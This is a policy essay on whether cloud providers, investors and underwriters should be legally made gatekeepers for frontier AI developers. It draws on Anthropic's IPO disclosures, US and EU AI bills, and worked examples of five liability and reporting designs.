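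Warnings could still encourage safety if investors paid less for the shares of a dangerous company. But Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offering price, despite the warnings. Investors may have already taken the risks into account, or they may have ignored them. Either way, they would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

Outsiders can use a candid prospectus in other lawsuits, for example as evidence that a developer knew about a danger and failed to prevent it. Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A developer that expects such suits has some reason to disclose less, even though Section 11 encourages disclosure.

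### A second prospectus for everyone else

Shortly before the sale, Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, argued that Anthropic should fill the gap by filing a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm its products could do to people other than investors (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The statement would explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

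Chakravorti compared Anthropic's prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks compiled with the charity Oxfam. In the prospectus, Anthropic mentions people's overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of human skills. The register's examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on one. Few of these harms are likely to involve Anthropic's own models, so the company would need rules on which ones to report.

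Delaware law already provides a basis for such a document. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people affected by its conduct, and the company must report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic has so far described its efforts rather than their results.

But someone would need to check and enforce a second document. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the people affected, can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for failing to balance these interests. Without further legal changes, a Public Risk Statement would therefore resemble the safety frameworks that developers already publish. Congress could let injured outsiders sue over false statements in it, but they would still have to show that the false statement caused their injury. An investor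 who overpaid for a share can show this easily, but it is hard for a stranger who never read the document.

Gadinis, who had earlier proposed that gatekeepers report their suspicions, considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's approach. In scandals such as Enron and FTX, insiders knew about the problem long before outsiders did. A second prospectus would have the same weakness if the developer alone decided what went into it.

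### What SpaceX and OpenAI have filed

SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75bn in June 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Ortutay found that its risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, compared with 93 of 335 for Anthropic. Gadinis pointed out that SpaceX told investors Grok's "Spicy" image setting and "Unhinged" voice setting were meant to give users more flexibility and control. SpaceX said this five months after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images.

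An investor would struggle to prove this description false, because it concerns what SpaceX intended. A claim that the description left out important facts about the harm would be stronger, but only if those facts did not appear elsewhere in the prospectus. The length of a risk section is also poor evidence of how safe a company is. Anthropic's longer section gives investors more information and the company and its underwriters more protection.

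OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement to the SEC, but said a listing "may be a while". The draft creates no liability under Section 11 because nobody has bought shares under it.

### Could later lawsuits discipline developers?

So far, regulators have had the most success penalizing simple false claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. Proving that a company does not have a technology is much easier than proving that its safety tests were inadequate.

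Tesla's shareholders brought something closer to the second kind of claim when they sued over statements by the company and Elon Musk about the safety and abilities of its driver-assistance software. A federal judge in California dismissed their complaint in September 2024, finding among other things that some of the statements concerned future plans. The shareholders had sued for fraud, which requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Section 11 doesn't require that proof, so a similar claim about a prospectus might have a better chance.

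Boeing's case shows that a company can be penalised for a safety claim if it already had contrary evidence. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, Boeing already knew that a flight-control system posed a safety problem. A second 737 MAX crashed the following March, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200m, about one day's revenue, without admitting wrongdoing. The money was for investors rather than the victims' families.

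A developer that falsely reported a training pause or hid a failed test could face similar claims, but shareholders would have little basis to sue one that disclosed its inadequate testing. Promises made outside the prospectus are also harder to enforce. When trading opened on 19 November, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Section 11 does not cover that remark, so investors would probably have to prove fraud.

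The underwriters lost their power to withhold support when the sale closed. They will have to investigate again if Anthropic hires them for another public sale of shares or bonds, but the company had plenty of cash even before the listing and may not need another sale for years.

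## Should the law make them gatekeepers, and by what design?

A cloud provider has power over a developer for as long as the developer needs its machines, while an underwriter's power ends when the share sale closes. American lawmakers who wanted suppliers to help oversee AI have therefore looked mainly to cloud providers. Their two best-known attempts, one federal and one in California, stalled.

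### The federal plan to identify cloud customers

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) said the rule would help detect foreign cyberattacks and stop people from using American services against American interests.

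Providers would have had to certify to the department every year that they had an adequate identification programme. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), they would have described how they verified customers and their owners, how they learned about changes of ownership, and which tools they used to detect malicious activity. They would also have had to report on the programmes of their foreign resellers. The department could have exempted a provider and later withdrawn the exemption.

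This requirement is similar to a bank's duty to know its customers. Amazon would have learned nothing new from it about Anthropic, an American company whose identity it already knew. A second part of the proposal, which would have required reports on foreign customers training certain large models, was closer to AI safety, but the reports would not have had to cover whether the customer had tested anything.

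The proposal rested on two presidential orders. Donald Trump ordered the identification rules in January 2021, and Joe Biden added the reports on AI training in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department finished the rule. The 2021 order remained in force, so the department could still require identification, but it does not appear to have completed the rule since.

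### California's duties for computing clusters

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have gone further. It would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to have written procedures for customers who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The operator would have had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model and be able to shut down the machines involved, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The developers' duties would have applied to models whose training used at least $100m of computing power.

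The bill required operators to have the means to shut down a customer, but did not specify when to do so. A provider that learned a developer had skipped a safety test could have kept its shutdown procedure ready and continued to serve that developer.

In a March 2024 letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that operators would have to collect personal information, keep records for seven years and give them to state officials on request (EFF, 2024). This is a serious concern if the rule covers ordinary cloud customers. It matters less if the rule covers only companies spending $100m on a training run, although their employees' details would still be in the records.

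Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), he agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. His objections concerned which models the bill covered, not the duties of cluster operators. California dropped those duties anyway when it passed SB 53 the following year.

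### Who the current laws and bills cover

By early December 2026, almost every AI safety law or serious American bill put its main duties on developers.

| Law or bill | Status | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In effect | Frontier developers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted | Frontier developers |
| EU AI Act | Taking effect in stages | Companies that put models or AI systems on the market, with some duties for importers and distributors |
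| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Frontier developers and the organisations that verify their safety |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Frontier developers |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in Congress | Anyone who develops or deploys superintelligent AI |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both regulate companies that train models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, which also defines its duties by type of developer. Amazon would have duties under such laws for frontier models it trained itself, but not for hosting Claude or owning shares in Anthropic.

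Lawmakers could copy a rule in the EU's AI Act. A distributor that has reason to believe a high-risk AI system breaks the Act's requirements must not sell it until the fault is corrected. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants. The Act has no equivalent rule for distributors of general-purpose models, so a cloud provider that sells Claude under Anthropic's name does not have to withdraw it if Anthropic skipped a safety test.

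The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, which give them influence over it, but they could not serve as its auditor because the bill treats that financial tie as a reason to distrust their judgement.

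Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but the comparison describes no duties for cloud providers or investors.

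Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act, which they presented as a set of duties for frontier labs, with civil penalties and emergency powers (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The superintelligence ban uses broader language. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, states that no "person or entity" could develop or deploy a superintelligent system. A cloud provider that sold one to its customers would arguably be deploying it. It is less clear whether renting out the machines that trained it would count as developing it.

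Sanders has also proposed restricting the supply of computing power directly. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. A moratorium would slow careful and careless developers alike, and cloud providers would not have to tell them apart.

### Four positions on who should act

Governments already make large companies police other companies. *The New Gatekeepers*, by the law professor Rory Van Loo, describes how American agencies have required Facebook to monitor app developers' privacy safeguards, Citibank to audit call centres for deceptive sales, and Exxon to review environmental standards on offshore platforms. These large companies have staff and information that the agencies lack, and their business partners cannot easily ignore them. A law requiring Amazon to police Anthropic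 would therefore not be a new kind of regulation.

One position is that partners should pay when they profit from a dangerous developer and could have stopped it. Spier and Van Loo make a general case for holding platforms liable, though they write about online platforms, not AI investors. The families who sued Google and Microsoft have made a similar argument in court.

Supporters' best argument for making investors and cloud partners liable is that they share in the gains from AI but bear little of the harm. Amazon and Google receive 28% of any increase in Anthropic's value, but would normally owe nothing to people its models harmed. Liability would give them a reason to ask for safety tests, and they could choose which tests were worth having without waiting for a legislature. Pollution rose after American law reduced the liability of lenders and parent companies, which suggests that financial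 partners respond to liability.

Liability works less well where a partner has little influence to use, as with a minority shareholder that has already paid for its shares.

Heim and colleagues, as well as Egan and Heim, recommend the more limited step of giving cloud providers a few specific duties. Providers would identify customers and report large training runs, using records they already keep, and officials would make the difficult judgements about safety. But the providers' records cannot show whether a developer ran a safety test.

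Others would leave the matter to contracts, shareholder pressure and reputation. Choi's case for relying on contracts, which long predates frontier AI, supports this view, as do Tuch's doubts about third-party liability.

A contract can name a particular model, test and deadline, and the parties can change it when the technology changes. Microsoft's own terms were enough for it to disable services for the Israeli military unit without a gatekeeper statute. But although partners have had years to negotiate safety conditions, the payment conditions known from Anthropic's filings concern revenue and computing capacity. The people a model might harm are not parties to these contracts, so they cannot ask for better terms.

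The last position is that the government should regulate developers directly. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

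Direct regulation puts the duty on the company that has the evidence and can fix the problem. Unlike a cloud provider, an inspector can read the company's test results and object without losing a customer. Independent back-checks were also part of the reform that cut false pollution reports in Gujarat. The White House has moved partly in this direction. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

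Insurers could supplement inspectors by charging careless developers higher premiums. Law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for requiring developers to carry liability insurance. But Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe, so insurance would probably work better for smaller accidents.

Supporters of direct regulation still have to explain why cloud providers should be allowed to stay silent about breaches they discover. A government inspector may not be present when a developer skips a test, and Congress may take years to fund enough inspectors. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would not take effect for 18 months. A provider that learns of a breach during that time could be a useful source of information, even if it would be bad at judging compliance.

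### One skipped test under five designs

Suppose a developer has promised to spend two weeks testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, but releases the model without running the test. A cloud provider hosts the model and sells it to its own customers. On the day of the release, one of the provider's engineers learns from a colleague at the developer that the test never happened.

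The provider would lose $60m in profit if it stopped serving the model until the developer ran the test. Running the test and fixing any problem would lower the chance of a disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%. A disaster would cause $50bn of harm, of which the developer could pay $10bn.

Suspending the model would prevent an expected $200m of harm and cost the provider $60m, so it would be worthwhile unless it also cost the developer and its customers more than about $140m. But a provider with no liability and no duty to act would gain nothing from the suspension, so it would probably keep selling the model.

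#### Shared liability with a cap

Under the first design, the provider would pay for harm that the developer could not pay for, up to a cap. The cap could be ten times the provider's annual revenue from the developer, following Coffee's proposal for auditors. If the developer paid the provider $3bn a year, the cap would be $30bn.

Suspending the model would save the provider an expected $120m in liability (0.4% of $30bn), twice the $60m profit it would lose. The provider would therefore threaten to suspend service, and the developer might agree to run the test before the provider had to follow through. If liability were capped at $5bn, suspension would save only $20m, so the provider would keep selling the model. The cap would have to exceed $15bn for suspension to save the provider more than it lost.

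The provider would remain liable for the 0.1% risk left after the test, at an expected cost of $30m, and would pass that cost on to the developer. It might also demand the right to inspect the developer's work, which would make it a better gatekeeper but give a competitor access to sensitive information. The provider would be liable regardless of what it knew, so it could not protect itself by telling its engineers to avoid the subject.

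Under the same rule, an investor with no votes and no further payments to make would owe money for a decision it could not influence. A fairer version would apply only to investors and partners with a contractual power to intervene.

#### A duty to check and report

The second design would require the provider to tell a regulator within, say, three days that a promised test had not taken place. The provider would not have to decide whether the model was dangerous. Because the report would be factual, requiring it should raise fewer free-speech problems than ordering the provider to give an opinion about the model.

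The engineer found out only by chance. Before putting any new model on sale, a provider could routinely ask the developer to sign a list of completed tests. The signature would not prove that the tests had happened, but a developer hiding a skipped test would have to lie in a document it knew a regulator could read. An honest employee would also have a specific statement to contradict.

The provider might still stay silent to avoid losing the developer's business. Suppose reporting a breach creates a 20% chance of losing a client worth $1.5bn in future profit, an expected cost of $300m. If regulators discover half of all unreported breaches, the penalty for silence must exceed $600m. If reports are confidential and every provider has the same duty, the developer cannot easily tell who reported it or switch to a provider less likely to report. If that lowers the chance of losing the client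 to 2%, a penalty above $60m is enough.

Banks have responded to penalties for not reporting by reporting too much. A short list of reportable breaches, such as a missing test or a false signature, should produce fewer useless reports than a duty to report anything suspicious.

Once a gatekeeper reports a developer, the outcome depends on the regulator. If releasing a model two weeks early earned the developer $100m, the developer could pay SB 53's maximum penalty of $1m and keep $99m. A report would be much more useful under a law that let the government block the model.

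#### A duty to suspend on a regulator's order

Under the third design, the provider would have to suspend the model if a regulator ordered it to. Officials would take responsibility for the decision, and the provider would not have to defend it to an angry customer.

In this case, the provider knows about the missing test but has no duty to tell anyone, so the regulator may never issue an order. The design would work only if combined with a duty to report.

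The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a proposed bill, would apply the same idea to developers by requiring certain companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model that was causing catastrophic harm. A company that disobeyed an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20m a day.

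That power would not help when a developer skips a test, because no catastrophe would have happened yet. A company making more than $20m a day from the model could also afford to ignore the order, at least for a while. If the order also bound the cloud provider, the government would have a second way to stop the model and would depend less on the size of the fine.

An order should apply to a named model for a limited time, perhaps 14 days, with a quick appeal. Two weeks would be long enough to run the missing test. Hospitals and other essential users may need an exemption or an older model in the meantime.

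#### Safety covenants in funding contracts

A covenant is a promise in a financing agreement, usually with a penalty for breaking it. Under the fourth design, the law would require large investments and loans to include safety covenants. The developer would promise not to release a model before completing listed tests. If it broke that promise, the investor could withhold its next payment or charge more interest.

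A four-percentage-point rise in the interest rate, like the one in Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic, would cost a developer with a $10bn loan about $15m over two weeks. If releasing early earned the developer $100m, it would accept the penalty. Withholding the next payment would hurt a start-up that was running out of money, but not a company with more than $100bn in the bank.

The investor may also not know about the missing test. In this case, the cloud provider knows, but its contract may forbid it from disclosing a customer's confidential information. Even if the investor finds out, it can waive the penalty to protect the value of its shares in the developer.

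A legislature could deal with these problems by making the penalty automatic, allowing the cloud provider to share evidence of a breach, and giving an independent trustee the right to enforce the covenant. The result would be less flexible than an ordinary contract, and flexibility is much of the reason to use contracts. A lighter rule would only require investors and developers to publish their safety covenants or state that they had none, so that shareholders and journalists could ask why they had none.

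#### A safe harbour for partners that investigate

The fifth design is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it takes certain steps. If a partner investigated a possible breach and promptly reported what it found, no one could use what it had learned as grounds to sue it for aiding the developer.

This would help the provider in this case, because its engineer's discovery could otherwise become evidence that it knew about the danger. A supplier that can safely investigate and report a suspicion also has less reason to avoid the facts. A chip supplier's knowledge became an issue in December 2026, when members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a customer, Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it, and Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness", according to Hashim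 and colleagues.

The safe harbour gives a partner less reason to look for problems. In the earlier example, where one model in ten had a serious defect, a provider that never reviewed models expected to pay only $2m per model. If reviewing and reporting ended its liability, it would spend up to $2m on each review. A thorough test for biological risks could well cost more than that.

The protection must also have limits, or a partner could report a suspicion and then stop investigating, as Tuch warned. The FRONTIER Act's rules for the organisations that would verify developers' safety suggest a way to prevent this. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless its report had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A safe harbour for cloud providers could likewise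 require a specific report and cooperation with any order that followed.

| Design | What the provider does | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared liability with a $30bn cap | Threatens to suspend service | Probably goes off sale until the developer runs the test |
| Duty to check and report | Reports the missing test | Stays on sale unless a regulator can block it |
| Duty to suspend on order | Waits for an order | Stays on sale if the regulator never finds out |
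| Safety covenants | Nothing, unless it is also an investor or can share the evidence | Stays on sale if the developer can afford the penalty |
| Safe harbour | Can report without creating evidence against itself | Stays on sale unless the provider or a regulator acts |

Only shared liability is likely to stop the release by itself, and it does so by letting the provider decide how much risk is acceptable. Reporting, suspension and the safe harbour work better together. The provider would report the missing test and be protected for doing so, the regulator would decide whether to stop the model, and the provider would carry out that decision. This combination needs a capable regulator, so it can supplement direct regulation of developers but not replace it.

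### Would this give cloud providers too much power?

Van Loo warns that badly designed enforcement duties could give large companies broad, unaccountable authority. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already control much of the computing power that independent developers need. If they also decided which models were safe, a developer might have to accept their views on prices, politics or business strategy to stay online. The government could misuse the same power, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

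The law would limit providers' power if it had them report problems but left a public authority to judge those reports. Providers could not suspend a developer under the law without an order from that authority, and the developer could challenge the order in court. The law could also forbid orders that punish a developer for having stricter limits than the government wants. These protections depend on courts acting quickly, because a developer that wins its appeal after six months may already have lost its customers.

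### What if the provider sells a competing model?

A cloud provider that competes with the developer it hosts already has a commercial reason to delay the developer's models. A duty to investigate could also give it an excuse to ask for the developer's test results, product plans and release dates.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this problem for auditors by excluding those with a financial interest in the developer. The law cannot exclude cloud providers from hosting in the same way, because few other companies have enough machines. But it could keep them out of the assessment. An independent verifier would see the test results, and the provider would receive only a certificate or a suspension order.

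The same conditions would have to apply to the provider's own models, or the provider would gain an advantage from every suspension. If a developer still owed minimum payments during a suspension, the provider could put the money in escrow until a regulator or court decided whether the suspension was justified. The provider could not then profit from a false accusation.

### Could developers move abroad?

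A developer could avoid the rules by training and hosting its models in a country that has no such rules. If it could move easily, a suspension would cost its American provider money and prevent little harm.

A frontier developer would be slow to relocate because it needs a very large number of chips in one place and enough electricity to run them. It also needs customers, and a government can regulate developers that sell in its market even if they train their models elsewhere. The EU's AI Act does this for companies that put models on the European market, and an American law could do the same. A rule could also cover services resold abroad, as the Commerce Department's identification proposal would have done by making American providers responsible for reporting on their foreign resellers.

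These measures would not apply to a foreign developer that used its own computers and published its model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model, and no single supplier could withdraw it. An American gatekeeper law would leave that danger to other governments and international agreements, but it could still cover developers that depend on American suppliers.

### Would smaller developers lose access?

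Cloud providers might drop small developers, as banks have dropped small customers. If a provider had to spend $2m a year checking each developer it hosts, it would keep a client that earned it $500m in profit, but not a start-up that earned it $1m. Venture funds might also stop backing start-ups if a $50m investment could make them liable for ten times as much.

A size threshold avoids much of this. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would treat a developer as "large" only if it and its affiliates had more than $50m in revenue and had spent at least $1bn on AI development over the previous three years. Duties for cloud providers could use the same threshold, and passive investors could be exempt from liability altogether. A provider would then have no extra checks to make on a start-up that had spent $200m.

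A small developer could still train a dangerous model, especially as computing gets cheaper. The July text would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act instead defines a frontier model by what it can do, not by how much computing went into it. A gatekeeper law could use spending to decide which customers a provider must check routinely, and capability to decide which models a regulator can suspend.

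Some small developers might still lose their cloud provider. SB 1047 would have created a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and SB 53 kept the idea. Such a cluster could serve start-ups that commercial providers had turned away, if the state paid for enough chips.
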